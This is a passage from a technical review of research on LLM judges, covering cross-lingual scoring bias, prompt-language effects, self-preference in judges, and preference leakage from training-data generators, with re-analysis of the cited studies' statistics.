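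Pointwise scores can show the opposite bias, as in the higher scores that Zhou, Resck and colleagues found for Hindi and Hebrew. To test whether uncertainty could explain these scores, they measured how surprising the responses were to the models underlying their reward models. Languages with more surprising text also had higher average scores, with a rank correlation of 0.81. Within a single language, though, more surprising chat responses tended to get lower scores, so uncertainty alone can't explain why whole languages score higher. Researchers can't assume that a bias for or against English in one judging format will hold in another.

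### The language and style of the prompt

Most of these studies gave the judge one prompt and changed only the text. Mehrabi, Aliannejadi and Siro (2026), in *Prompting Strategy Effects Depend on the Judge*, varied the prompt too. They tested nine prompting strategies with four judges across 27 languages and 13 datasets, and collected 1.07 million scores from 1 to 5. The judges were Aya Expanse 32B, Gemma 3 27B and two sizes of Qwen2.5, all open models from 2024 or early 2025. Eighteen of the languages were low-resource African languages such as Yoruba, Igbo and Wolof.

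The simplest strategy gave the judge only instructions and a rubric. Others added examples of good and bad answers, assigned the judge an expert role, or asked it to reason step by step. One strategy sampled three reasoned verdicts and took the most common score. Another asked the judge to translate the text into English first. Of the last two, one translated the instructions into the language of the text, and the other kept them in English but told the judge not to penalise text in another language.

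Mehrabi and colleagues then calculated how much of the variation in scores each factor accounts for:

$$\eta^2 = \frac{\text{variation associated with the factor}}{\text{total variation}}$$

The choice of judge accounted for 8.7% of the variation and the choice of strategy for 1.2%. The interaction between the two, meaning that a strategy affects different judges differently, accounted for 5.6%. Suppose a new prompt raises one judge's score from 4 to 5 and lowers another's from 5 to 4. The old and new prompts then both average 4.5, as do the two judges, so all the variation comes from the interaction. Averaging the two judges' scores would make it look as if the prompt had no effect.

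Translated instructions had this kind of effect. The second column of the table compares them with the simplest English prompt. The correlations are with human ratings of machine translations in SSA-MTE, a dataset of African languages. For those correlations, the English prompt is the one with the warning about other languages.

| Judge | Change in score with translated instructions | Correlation, English instructions | Correlation, translated instructions |
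|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 27B | +0.83 | 0.406 | 0.455 |
| Aya Expanse 32B | −0.32 | 0.326 | 0.219 |
| Qwen2.5 32B | −0.20 | 0.398 | 0.414 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | −0.10 | 0.335 | 0.356 |

Translated instructions brought three judges slightly closer to human ratings and moved Aya Expanse further away, even though Aya Expanse and both Qwen judges all gave lower scores. A change in a judge's average score therefore does not reliably show whether the translated prompt helped.

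Gemma's gain of 0.83 starts from an unusually low baseline, which probably also inflates the interaction. Its scores with the simplest prompt were low, for instance 2.29 on question answering, but resembled the other judges' scores with other prompts. Aya Expanse's average drop comes entirely from four languages: Yoruba (−2.16), Hausa (−1.56), Swahili (−1.20) and Persian (−1.19). Its average change across the other 15 languages is zero. Native speakers checked only some of the translated prompts, so a bad translation could explain part of the drop in Yoruba or Hausa. This is less likely for Persian, whose prompt they did check.

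The LLM judges in Zhou, Resck and colleagues' study received instructions in the language of each text, so the prompts may have caused some of the differences in their scores between languages. The prompts can't have caused all of the differences, because the reward models received no instructions and their scores shifted too.

How well a prompting strategy works for one judge doesn't reliably predict how well it works for another. When the strategies were ranked separately for each judge, the average correlation between rankings was 0.46 for translations in high-resource languages, 0.04 for translations in low-resource languages, and close to zero or negative for summaries. Assigning an expert role gave the highest average correlation with human ratings, 0.483, but that average combines SSA-MTE with two English-only datasets, so it is weak evidence of which prompt works best outside English.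 On SSA-MTE alone, translated instructions worked better for Gemma.

When judging summaries with step-by-step reasoning, scores varied across languages by 2.1% of the average score, against 2.5% for prompts with examples. The advantage of step-by-step reasoning looks much larger in the overall figures because Mehrabi and colleagues didn't use it for translation, where scores varied most between languages. Summaries were the only task in that comparison where they used it.

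Except on SSA-MTE, the judges scored reference answers written by people. Scores on question answering and reference translations averaged above 4.5 out of 5, which left little room for a better prompt to show an effect. When some of the judges scored model output instead, the averages fell and the scores spread out. Aya Expanse's average, for example, fell from 4.35 to 3.68, and its standard deviation rose from 0.68 to 1.41. Mehrabi and colleagues also found that Fleiss' kappa fell towards zero on the reference answers despite substantial raw agreement, which supports reading Fu and Liu's low kappas the same way.

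The choice of data changed the apparent effect of language even more. In translation, language accounted for 0.325 of the variation, far more than the judge or the strategy. This fell to 0.030 without SSA-MTE, which supplied about three quarters of the translations. A difference in scores between languages is evidence of bias only if the texts are equally good, and the SSA-MTE translations came from real systems, which translate some languages better than others. Much of the original effect could therefore be judges correctly giving bad translations lower scores.

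### Dialogues in Estonian, Finnish and Hungarian

Translating a test set costs money and can damage it, so Chung and Freienthal (2026) had six models write new customer-support conversations in Estonian, Finnish, Hungarian and English for *Cross-Lingual Stability of LLM Judges Under Controlled Generation*. The models followed the same instructions for each language, which set details such as the industry, the customer's problem and the number of messages. GPT-5 mini then scored 100 conversations per model and language, and the researchers checked whether it ranked the six models the same way in each language.

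The rankings for grammar, readability and fluency were similar across the three Finno-Ugric languages, with a Kendall's tau of at least 0.70. For coherence, Chung and Freienthal report a tau of −0.06 between Estonian and Hungarian and −0.17 between Finnish and Hungarian, and conclude that judgments of coherence don't carry over between languages. The average scores in the same paper don't support this:

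| Model that wrote the dialogues | Estonian | Finnish | Hungarian |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 mini | 2.99 | 2.97 | 2.99 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 2.98 | 2.99 | 2.99 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 2.93 | 2.89 | 2.94 |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 2.72 | 2.81 | 2.79 |
| Command-R | 2.56 | 2.64 | 2.57 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 2.34 | 2.62 | 2.63 |

The order is nearly the same in every language. Between Estonian and Hungarian, only Command-R and Llama 3.1 8B swap places, and the top two models tie in Hungarian, so tau is about 0.8. In an appendix, the researchers also describe the Finnish and Hungarian coherence rankings as stable, which contradicts their main text. Until someone explains this contradiction, the study is not good evidence that judges rank coherence inconsistently.

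Another measure did change a lot between languages. GPT-5 mini had to infer the instructions used to generate each conversation, such as the industry and the problem. GPT-4.1 mini came first in Estonian, Llama 3.3 70B in Finnish and Claude Sonnet 4 in Hungarian. But the conversations aren't translations of each other, and a model may follow instructions better in one language than in another. Chung and Freienthal accept that they can't fully rule out such differences in the conversations. When six judges repeated this task on the Finnish conversations, their accuracy differed by less than 2 points. All six could have the same weakness, or the differences between languages could lie in the conversations themselves.

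Translating the judge's instructions into Estonian changed the scores by less than 0.05 points, so GPT-5 mini seems far less sensitive to prompt language than Gemma or Aya Expanse, at least in Estonian.

### Using disagreement to correct verdicts

If a judge's verdicts differ between languages, some of them must be right, and a judge might be able to work out which. Fu and Lu (2026), in *When Languages Disagree*, built a method called SEMJ on this idea. The judge translates a question and answer into other languages and gives a separate verdict and explanation for each of four versions. If the verdicts differ, the judge sees all four with their explanations and judges the item again, for up to three rounds. The method stops early if more than 80% of the language pairs agree. In a three-to-one split only half the pairs agree, so the verdicts must be unanimous for it to stop early.

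The method changes how the judge reaches a verdict without training the judge, but it requires many more model calls. Fu and Lu suggest that the revised verdicts could later serve as training data, which would avoid most of the extra calls.

Most tests of the method used Qwen2.5-7B, a small model from 2024. Half the answers being judged were right, so guessing would score 50%. The middle column shows the results when the judge reconsidered its verdict in the original language only.

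| Test | Original judge | Reconsidering in one language | SEMJ |
|---|---|---|---|
| XCOPA (cause and effect) | 58.6% | 60.7% | 63.4% |
| Wino-X (ambiguous pronouns) | 67.0% | 68.8% | 72.9% |
| Wino-X, translation version | 49.0% | 49.0% | 50.4% |
| XStoryCloze (story endings) | 74.5% | 75.6% | 78.8% |
| Belebele (reading) | 62.5% | 63.5% | 63.9% |
| MMLU-ProX (exam questions) | 56.2% | 58.5% | 60.3% |

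SEMJ did best on all six tests, but part of its gain came simply from reconsidering, which accounts for 2.1 of the 4.7 points on XCOPA. Stronger judges also gained on XCOPA, with GPT-4.1 rising from 82.8% to 85.4% and Claude Sonnet 4.5 from 85.5% to 88.6%.

Fu and Lu argue that verdicts in different languages contain complementary information. They counted an item as solved if the verdict was right in at least one language, and this share rose as they added languages. But it would also rise if the verdicts were random. A judge that flipped a coin in each of four languages would be right at least once on 94% of items. Repeated verdicts in a single language gave a smaller rise, so verdicts vary more between languages than within one, but the extra variation may be noise. A simple majority vote across languages lowered XCOPA accuracy from 58.6% to 49.0%, no better than guessing.

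The stronger evidence comes from the judge's revisions. When fewer than three quarters of the language pairs agreed, the judge changed about 18% of its verdicts in the first round, and at least about two thirds of those changes corrected a mistake. When the languages mostly agreed, it changed 5.7% of its verdicts, and only about half of those changes were corrections. Disagreement between languages therefore helps identify verdicts worth checking again.

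SEMJ also raised Fleiss' kappa, but the values are hard to interpret. Before any revision, GPT-4.1 was right 94.6% of the time on XStoryCloze, with a reported kappa of 0.29. At that accuracy, verdicts in two languages can differ on at most about 11% of items, so kappa should be at least 0.78 if yes-or-no verdicts are balanced. The researchers probably calculated kappa from whether each verdict was right or wrong. Nearly all of those marks would be "right", as lopsided as the verdicts in the 25-language study.

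Higher agreement didn't always mean higher accuracy, either. When Fu and Lu let the judge continue for up to five rounds on XCOPA, its kappa kept rising, but its accuracy peaked in the third round and then fell.

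## Judges scoring their own answers: bias or deserved preference?

When a judge ranks its own answer first, it may be biased, or the answer may be the best one. Since 2024, researchers have tried several ways to separate these explanations. Their results range from a strong preference for a judge's own answers to a clear preference against them.

### Do judges recognise their own writing?

Panickssery, Bowman and Feng (2024), in *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations*, tested whether judges favour their own text because they recognise it. GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and a small Llama 2 model summarised 1,000 news articles from each of two collections, XSUM and CNN/DailyMail, which also contain human-written summaries. Each model then saw one of its own summaries next to one from another source. The researchers asked it which summary was better, to measure self-preference, and which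 one it had written, to measure self-recognition. Both scores are the probability the model gave to its own summary, averaged over the two presentation orders.

GPT-4 identified its own summaries with 73.5% accuracy, compared with 50% for guessing. All three models also tended to prefer their own summaries, but Llama 2's results mean little because it changed its preference in 89% of pairs when the order of the summaries changed.

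The researchers had no independent measure of quality, but they had indirect evidence of bias. Suppose GPT-4 gives its own summaries a 0.7 probability of being better than GPT-3.5's. If GPT-3.5 applied the same standard, it would give its own summaries 0.3, and the two would add up to 1. If GPT-3.5 instead gives its own summaries 0.5, the sum is 1.2, and the two models can't both be right. Every pair of models in the study had a sum above 1.

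To test whether recognition causes the preference, Panickssery and colleagues trained GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 to pick out their own summaries. After training on examples from 500 articles, both models exceeded 90% accuracy, and their self-preference rose roughly in line with their self-recognition. This suggests a causal link, but the recognition and preference tests both showed the model a pair of summaries and asked for a "1" or a "2". A model trained to answer with the number of its own summary may keep doing so when asked which summary is better.

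Later work casts doubt on whether models can generally recognize their own output. *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text* (Żatuchin, 2026) cites two studies that found no consistent self-recognition across ten models.

### Questions with a checkable answer

A strong model's summaries may be better, and Panickssery and colleagues acknowledge that they did not control for this. *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?* (Chen, Wei and colleagues, 2025) used maths problems, multiple-choice questions and programming tasks, whose answers a program can check. Eleven judges from the Qwen2.5, Llama 3 and Gemma 2 families compared their own answers with those of the same seven opponents. The researchers then looked at pairs in which exactly one answer was right.

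They calculated two rates. Legitimate self-preference is the share of a judge's votes for itself that were correct. Harmful self-preference is how often the judge chose its own answer when that answer was wrong. Qwen2.5-72B scored high on both. On the maths problems, about 97% of its votes for itself were correct, but it chose its own answer in 86% of the cases where only the opponent was right.

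These figures are compatible because a strong model is seldom wrong. Suppose a judge answers correctly in 95 of 100 pairs. It votes for its own answer in 93 of those pairs and in four of the five where its answer is wrong. Then 93 of its 97 votes for itself are correct (96%), although it also votes for 80% of its own wrong answers.

The 86% is less reliable than it looks. It gives equal weight to all seven opponents, including weak ones that rarely solved a problem Qwen2.5-72B had failed. Against GPT-4o, the strongest opponent, the rate was 53%. A judge that can't solve a problem may also fail to recognise the right solution, even when the wrong one isn't its own. The harmful rate therefore includes ordinary mistakes as well as self-preference.

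For open-ended answers, researchers need another measure of quality. *Beyond the Surface* (2025) uses the majority verdict of three other models, GPT-4o-mini, Gemini 1.5 Flash and DeepSeek-V3, on advice, factual questions and translations from German. It measures self-preference as how much more a judge favors its own answers than that verdict does. According to Żatuchin, rewriting both answers in the same style reduced this self-preference by a third to a half. Much of it therefore seems to depend on style, though rewriting can also change how good an answer is. The three reference models may also share preferences that people don't have.

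### Other models' mistakes as a control

Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, separated self-preference from ordinary mistakes by replacing the judge's own wrong answer with another model's wrong answer to the same question. The opponent's right answer stayed the same. For each question, the difference is

$$\Delta = P(\text{own wrong answer}) - P(\text{other model's wrong answer})$$

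Each P is the probability that the judge votes for the wrong answer when it is shown next to the right one. Qwen2.5-72B chose its own wrong maths solutions with an average probability of 54.1%. For other models' wrong solutions the figure was about 34%, so only the difference of 20 points counts as self-preference.

Roytburg and colleagues repeated four earlier studies with this control, including those of Panickssery and colleagues and of Chen, Wei and colleagues. For open-ended tasks, "wrong" means worse according to other models, such as GPT-5 for the news summaries. These are some of their results:

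| Judge | Task | Vote for own worse answer | Difference from other models' worse answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-72B | Maths | 54.1% | +20.0 points |
| Llama 3.3 70B | Maths | 21.4% | −3.8 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | Multiple choice (MMLU) | 65.4% | +23.3 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | Multiple choice (MMLU) | 18.7% | −12.6 |
| Gemma 2 9B | Open-ended instructions | 43.5% | +22.9 |
| GPT-4 | News summaries (XSUM) | 47.2% | −22.8 |
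| GPT-3.5 | News summaries (XSUM) | 50.0% | −19.8 |

In the last two rows, both GPT models gave more support to other models' inferior summaries than to their own, which undercuts the 2024 finding. Over all 37,448 comparisons, Roytburg and colleagues attribute 89.6% of the measured self-preference to judges' difficulty in assessing the answers, and only 10.4% to the judge's own authorship. That average combines large positive and negative differences, so it doesn't mean every judge has a small bias. The result for Qwen2.5-72B in maths comes from only 20 wrong answers.

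The control works only if the two wrong answers are about equally convincing. A large model's mistakes may look more convincing than a small model's, which would make large models seem more biased and small ones less so. Roytburg and colleagues checked for this by using only answers with the same error, or only models of similar ability. They report consistent results, though with more statistical uncertainty.

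### Pairs of equal quality

In *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges*, Yang, Hu and colleagues (2026) looked for answers of equal quality instead of asking judges to choose between a right and a wrong one. Twenty models answered 100 everyday prompts, such as how to clean a showerhead. GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro scored every answer from 0 to 10, and two answers counted as equal if their average scores differed by at most 0.25 points.

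Each model then judged its own answers against equally good ones from other models. The researchers counted how often it chose its own answer in both presentation orders. As a baseline, they had it compare pairs of other models' answers, picked one answer in each pair as the target and counted how often the judge chose that one in both orders. The self-preference score is the difference:

$$\beta = \rho_{\text{own}} - \rho_{\text{baseline}}$$

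| Judge | Chose own answer | Baseline | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| LongCat-Flash-Chat | 74.1% | 43.4% | +30.7 points |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 56.6% | 34.1% | +22.6 |
| Grok 4 Fast | 37.3% | 33.7% | +3.5 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 11.9% | 27.1% | −15.1 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 19.3% | 42.2% | −22.9 |

Of the 20 judges, eight favoured their own answers, nine favoured other models' answers, and three had self-preference scores near zero. But seven failed a basic competence test, which required choosing the better answer in at least 80% of pairs with a large difference in quality. Of the 13 that passed, six clearly favoured their own answers and four clearly favoured other models' answers.

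The quality matching is approximate. GPT-5's and Gemini's scores for the same answer differed by 0.54 points on average, more than twice the gap allowed within a pair. Three human experts grouped answers of similar quality, and their groupings agreed with the automatic labels on 79.8% of pairs, most of which were deliberately difficult.

A larger problem is that the target answer in each baseline pair is arbitrary, so the baseline does not remove general preferences for style, despite Yang and colleagues' argument that it does. If every judge liked long answers and LongCat wrote the longest ones, every judge, including LongCat, would choose LongCat's answers far more often than an arbitrary target. Yet the formula would count LongCat's choices as self-preference. Similarly, Claude's negative score could mean that its answers were unpopular with every judge. To rule this out, researchers have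 to compare how different judges treat the same answer.

### One answer, eight judges

Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues (2026), in *The Judge Is Not Impartial*, made this comparison with medical answers. Eight current models answered 620 questions that doctors in the United States had asked while treating patients. Each model then ranked all eight answers to every question, without seeing who had written them. The main measure, Answer Rank Bias, compares the place that a model gives its own answer with the average place that the other seven judges give it:

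$$D_{jq} = \frac{1}{7} \sum_{k \neq j} r_{kqj} - r_{jqj}$$

Here r_kqj is the rank judge k gives model j's answer to question q, where 1 is best. If the other judges rank an answer fifth on average and the model that wrote it ranks it third, the bias is +2. Being a good answer does not in itself raise the measured bias, because every judge ranks the same text.

Each of the eight models ranked its own answers higher than the other judges did, by 1.22 places on average. The middle columns below are calculated from the published biases and from how often each model ranked its own answer above a competitor's. The last column compares scores on a scale from 0 to 5.

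| Judge | Answer Rank Bias | Own judge's average place | Other judges' average place | Own score minus other judges' score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | +2.94 | 1.7 | 4.7 | +0.32 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | +2.22 | 1.4 | 3.7 | −0.75 |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | +1.24 | 2.8 | 4.1 | +0.67 |
| Claude Opus 5 | +0.97 | 1.0 | 2.0 | +0.02 |
| Qwen3.5 122B | +0.73 | 5.9 | 6.6 | +0.64 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | +0.68 | 4.0 | 4.7 | +0.55 |
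| Claude Sonnet 5 | +0.65 | 3.8 | 4.5 | −0.09 |
| Qwen3.8 27B | +0.32 | 6.7 | 7.0 | 0.00 |

A benchmark with GPT-5.6 Sol as its only judge would place Sol near the top, while the full panel places it fourth. Claude Opus 5 has a moderate Answer Rank Bias, but its score could hardly have been higher. The other judges already rank its answers second on average, so Opus could move them up only one place. Answer Rank Bias is therefore not a fair way to compare a model at the top of the ranking with one in the middle.

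The last column shows how much the choice of measure matters. GPT-5.6 Terra gave its own answers lower scores than the other judges did, but ranked them much higher. It probably marks all answers strictly. A raw difference in scores mixes a judge's strictness with its preference for its own answers. Ranking the answers removes the effect of strictness.

The bias was smaller in simulated patient consultations, between 0.53 and 0.62 places depending on how much of the conversation the judges saw. It was positive in every medical specialty, so the choice of judge mattered much more than the specialty.

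But disagreement with seven other models doesn't prove that a judge is wrong. GPT-5.6 Sol might score its own answers higher for a quality that doctors also value but that the other judges' scores don't reflect. Only human ratings could settle this, and Ansari and colleagues had not completed their blinded review by physicians.

### Do rubrics help?

A rubric breaks quality into separate criteria, which should leave less room for a judge's general preference for its own style. Ansari and colleagues gave their judges five criteria, including accuracy and completeness. When the judges ranked answers to 100 of the questions without these criteria, the bias was 1.26 places, almost the same as with them. This is a weak test of rubrics, because the judges didn't have to base their rankings on the criteria even when they had them.

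Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026) tested a stricter format, in which the judge answers a list of yes-or-no questions about each response. Ansari and colleagues report that self-preference persisted even when the criteria were fully objective. A judge can still be more lenient with its own text when deciding whether it meets a criterion.

Yang and colleagues had more success with another approach. They asked four biased judges to choose the better answer separately for relevance, accuracy, depth, logic and clarity, and took each judge's majority choice. This reduced the judges' self-preference score by 31.5% on average. The score has the weakness described above, so part of the reduction may come from a weaker preference for a style that all judges favor.

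### What happens when the judge is told who wrote the answer

Hiding who wrote each answer did not stop the medical judges from favouring their own. When Ansari and colleagues revealed the authors' names for 200 questions, the bias fell slightly, from 1.24 to 1.15 places.

Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges*, found a much clearer effect in the opposite direction. To remove writing style altogether, they had ten models each choose 20 story elements from the same list of 200 ready-made sentences, and repeated this 30 times per model. All ten models then scored the 300 selections from 1 to 7 for qualities such as originality and coherence. Each model's choices were distinctive enough that a simple program could identify which model had made a selection 50.7% of the time, against 10% by chance.

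Without labels, Kimi K2.6 scored its own selections 1.09 points higher than the others, while a small Qwen3.6 model scored its own 0.90 points lower. But most judges gave Kimi's selections high scores, so the researchers used a statistical model to account for how good each selection was and how strict each judge was. After this adjustment, the average self-preference was 0.003 points for the eight judges that used enough of the scale to tell selections apart. Across all ten judges it was 0.181 points, but the average effect was not significant in an analysis that let it vary between judges.

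The researchers then labeled each selection either "your own selection" or "another language model", and the label was true half the time. The same selections scored 0.43 points higher when labeled as the judge's own than when labeled as another model's, whether or not the label was true. All ten judges favored selections labeled as their own. Compared with their scores without labels, six of them both raised their scores for selections labeled as their own and lowered them for selections labeled as another model's.

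Chae and colleagues repeated the test with research proposals that another model had rewritten in a uniform style. Labelling a proposal as the judge's own raised overall scores by about 0.2 points on a ten-point scale, but lowered feasibility scores by about 0.1.

The difference from the medical study could come from the wording. A judge can learn directly from "your own selection" that the work is its own. It can learn this from a name such as "Claude Sonnet 5" only if it knows its own name, and the reputation of that model or its competitors may also influence it. Panickssery and colleagues had already found mixed effects in 2024. When they swapped the source labels on XSUM summaries, GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 switched to the summary labelled as their own, but the labels made no clear difference on CNN/DailyMail.

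### A shared taste for model-written text

A judge may also choose its own text because it likes model-written text in general. Laurito and colleagues (2025) called this "AI-AI bias". They collected descriptions of 109 products, 100 research papers and 250 films, each with one version by a person and one by each of five models. The same five models then chose between the human version and a model's version. The models were GPT-3.5, GPT-4, Llama 3.1 70B, Mixtral 8x22B and Qwen2.5 72B, so the results are out of date for current judges.

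For each type of item, the results form a table with five authors and five judges. Żatuchin used these tables to separate the general taste from self-preference, with an additive model:

$$y_{ij} = \mu + a_i + b_j + \gamma\,[i=j] + e_{ij}$$

The left side is how often judge j chose model i's text over the human text. On the right, μ is the overall average, a_i is how strongly the judges as a group favor model i's text, and b_j is how strongly judge j favors model-written text in general. The own-model premium, γ, applies only when author and judge are the same model, and e_ij is the residual.

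A smaller example shows what the model does:

| | Judge A | Judge B |
|---|---|---|
| Text by A | 90% | 80% |
| Text by B | 70% | 60% |

Judges A and B both prefer A's text to B's by 20 points, so Judge A favors its own text no more than Judge B does. In a complete table like this, the self-preference premium is the average of the cells where a model judges itself minus the average of the other cells. Here both averages are 75%, so the premium is zero.

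In the real data, a model chose its own product descriptions over the human ones 78.8% of the time, and other models' descriptions over the human ones 77.5% of the time, a premium of 1.3 percentage points. The premium was −1.0 points for research papers and 5.4 points for films. The pooled premium was 1.9 points, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.8 to 4.6.

To test whether 0.019 could be chance, Żatuchin reassigned the judges' names in all 120 possible ways and recalculated the premium each time. It was at least as large as the observed premium in 17 of the 120 (p = 0.14). The smallest true premium this test would detect 80% of the time is 0.034, so the result is good evidence against an average premium of 5 points, but the test could easily have missed one of 2 or 3 points. The film data alone don't rule out a larger premium, as their interval extends to 0.121.

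The models' shared preference was far stronger. All five chose GPT-4's product descriptions over the human-written ones 77% to 95% of the time, while people did so 36% of the time. Someone who looked only at GPT-4's verdicts on its own text could mistake this shared preference for self-preference.

By contrast, an analysis of the 21,828 individual choices produces a highly significant self-preference, because it treats every choice as separate evidence. But the percentages in the tables varied much more than random variation between choices could explain, and in one cell, repeated runs of the same test differed by 16 points. With five authors and five judges, each pooled analysis has only 15 cases in which a model judges itself, and more choices by the same models can't make up for that. Żatuchin calculates that adding models would improve the test more than adding items.

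The tables also can't show how a judge would choose between its own text and another model's, because one option was always human-written. Żatuchin runs a company that measures how AI systems describe brands and has declared an interest in the question, but the data and calculations are public.

### Why the results disagree

The studies use different definitions of an unbiased judge. They also differ in whether they count a judge's liking for its own answers as self-preference when all the other judges like those answers too:

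| Study | An unbiased judge... | Counts a taste that all judges share? |
|---|---|---|
| Chen, Wei and colleagues | never chooses its own wrong answer over a right one | Yes |
| Roytburg and colleagues | treats its own wrong answers like other models' wrong answers | Yes |
| Yang and colleagues | chooses its own answer as often as an arbitrary one of equal quality | Yes |
| Ansari and colleagues | ranks its own answer where the other judges rank it | No |
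| Chae and colleagues | scores its own work as its quality and the judge's strictness predict | No |
| Żatuchin | chooses its own text as often as its appeal to all judges predicts | No |

Roytburg and colleagues tested the same 11 models as Chen, Wei and colleagues, on the same three checkable tasks. Their findings differ mostly because their definitions differ. Roytburg and colleagues attribute most of what Chen, Wei and colleagues count as harmful self-preference to judges' failure to recognise a right answer.

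They also help explain the conflicting results on reasoning. Chen, Wei and colleagues found that Qwen2.5-7B chose its own wrong maths solutions 56.9% of the time when it answered at once, but 19.3% when it reasoned first. Roytburg and colleagues found no consistent benefit after applying their control, and in Yang and colleagues' equal-quality pairs, reasoning sometimes made self-preference slightly worse. Reasoning helps a judge find mistakes in its own solutions, so it chooses wrong ones less often, but reasoning helps much less when there is no mistake to find.

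The three studies in the lower half of the table define self-preference in nearly the same way, so their results must differ mainly because of the models and tasks. Ansari and colleagues found a clear bias in models from 2026 that ranked full medical answers. Chae and colleagues also tested models from 2026 and found almost no bias, but their judges scored selections of ready-made sentences. This suggests that self-preference depends on some feature of how a model writes or reasons, such as its style, its choice of detail, or wording to which it assigns high probability. Żatuchin's data contain full text, but the text comes from older models and is always compared with a human version.

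Claude Sonnet 4.5 had the strongest preference against its own answers in Yang and colleagues' study, while its successor, Claude Sonnet 5, favoured its own in the medical study. It is unclear why the results differ, because the model, the task and the definition of self-preference all changed between the studies. Yang and colleagues' judges also compared pairs of other models' answers, so their data should show how often the other judges chose Sonnet 4.5's answers. If those judges chose them about as rarely as Sonnet 4.5 did, its negative score reflects unpopular answers rather than a bias against itself.

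## Preference leakage: when the judge is related to the source of training data

An LLM judge can favour another model's answers if that model was trained on the judge's text. Developers often train a small model on responses from a large one, which costs less than paying people to write them, and then use the same large model to grade the small model's answers. The small model may have picked up habits that raise its scores without making its answers any better. Li, Sun and colleagues (2025) named and measured this problem in *Preference Leakage*.

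### Three roles and three relations

A data generator writes the responses that a student model is trained on, and a judge scores the student's answers. Preference leakage occurs when the judge is related to the data generator and therefore scores the student higher than an equally skilled, unrelated judge would. The student may come from a different company than the data generator, as with Vicuna, a Meta model trained further on ChatGPT conversations.

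Li and colleagues distinguish three relations between data generator and judge:

- **Same model:** GPT-4o writes the training data and grades the student.
- **Inheritance:** developers made one of the two by training the other further, or by training a model on the other's output.
- **Same family:** GPT-4o writes the data and GPT-4 Turbo grades the student.

Family preference can also exist when no training data links judge and candidate, and *Who Judges Matters* (2026) treats it as a separate problem.

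### The experiment

Li and colleagues drew 30,000 prompts from UltraFeedback, a public collection of instructions, and had GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Llama 3.3 70B each answer them. They trained two base models, Mistral 7B and Qwen2.5 14B, separately on each set of answers, which gave six student models. They used versions of the base models without instruction training, so that no other chat model's responses had shaped them at that stage.

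The students then answered the 500 questions of Arena-Hard and the 805 of AlpacaEval 2.0, two English benchmarks that use pairwise judging. The three data generators judged pairs of students that had the same base model and training prompts, so the students in each pair differed only in which generator had produced their training responses.

On AlpacaEval, GPT-4o and Gemini judged the same comparisons between two Mistral students, one trained on GPT-4o's responses and the other on Gemini's. GPT-4o chose the student trained on GPT-4o's responses in 55.1% of comparisons, while Gemini chose that student in 36.8%.

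### The preference leakage score

The score measures how much each judge favours its own student compared with the average of the two judges. With W_ij as the share of comparisons in which judge j prefers student i, it is

$$\mathrm{PLS}(i,j) = \frac{1}{2}\left(\frac{W_{ii} - A_i}{A_i} + \frac{W_{jj} - A_j}{A_j}\right)$$

A_i is the average of the two judges' win rates for student i, and A_j is the average for student j.

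The formula becomes simpler if each tie counts as half a win for both students. Their win rates then add up to 1 under each judge. Let g be the difference between the two judges' win rates for student i, and a their mean. Each judge's win rate for its own student is then g/2 above the average, and the averages for the two students are a and 1 − a:

$$\mathrm{PLS} = \frac{1}{2}\left(\frac{g}{2a} + \frac{g}{2(1-a)}\right) = \frac{g}{4a(1-a)}$$

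Suppose a student wins 0.618 of comparisons under its related judge and 0.382 under the other judge. The difference is 0.236 and the mean is 0.5, so the denominator is 1 and the score is 23.6%. When the students are evenly matched, the score is the gap between the judges' win rates. The score isn't the share of wrong verdicts. If the students were in fact equally good, each judge would have raised its own student's win rate by 11.8 points.

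The same gap between win rates produces a higher score when one student is much better than the other. Win rates of 0.6 and 0.4 give 20%, but 0.9 and 0.7 give 0.2/0.64, or 31%. Scores are therefore comparable only between pairs of students that are about equally well matched.

A preference that both judges share doesn't affect the gap, so the score avoids one problem that complicated several studies of self-preference. But the score can't show which judge is wrong. In the example, if people preferred the first student in 61.8% of comparisons, its related judge would be right and the other judge's error would account for the whole gap. If people preferred it in 38.2%, the reverse would be true. The score is 23.6% in both cases because the formula doesn't include any measure of quality. The formula also leaves out the third judge, which could have served as an outside reference.

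To find out which judges were biased, Li and colleagues had three people compare the student models' answers to 100 AlpacaEval questions. Measured against these human judgments, Gemini favoured its own students most and Llama favoured its own least. The order of the three judges is uncertain because the sample had only 100 questions.

### Which pairs showed leakage

Li and colleagues later added Claude 3.5 Sonnet, for a total of six pairs. All four models date from 2024, so these results are history for current judges. The scores are averages over the two benchmarks:

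| Data generators, also acting as judges | Mistral 7B students | Qwen2.5 14B students |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Flash | 23.6% | 27.9% |
| Llama 3.3 70B and Gemini 1.5 Flash | 16.4% | 21.9% |
| Gemini 1.5 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 11.8% | 14.8% |
| GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 10.4% | 11.7% |
| GPT-4o and Llama 3.3 70B | −0.1% | 1.7% |
| Llama 3.3 70B and Claude 3.5 Sonnet | −3.5% | 0.9% |

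The score for GPT-4o and Llama was close to zero with both base models. This could mean that neither judge favoured its own student, or that both had the same bias, because a score of zero only requires the two judges to agree. If both gave the GPT-4o student 60% of wins when people would give it 50%, the score would be zero and both judges would be wrong. Replacing GPT-4o with Llama as the judge would then not help, even though they come from different companies.

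*Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) found that judges gave higher scores to models whose answers resembled their own, whether or not the models were related. The average correlation between similarity and score was 0.84, and part of the relationship remained after controlling for accuracy.

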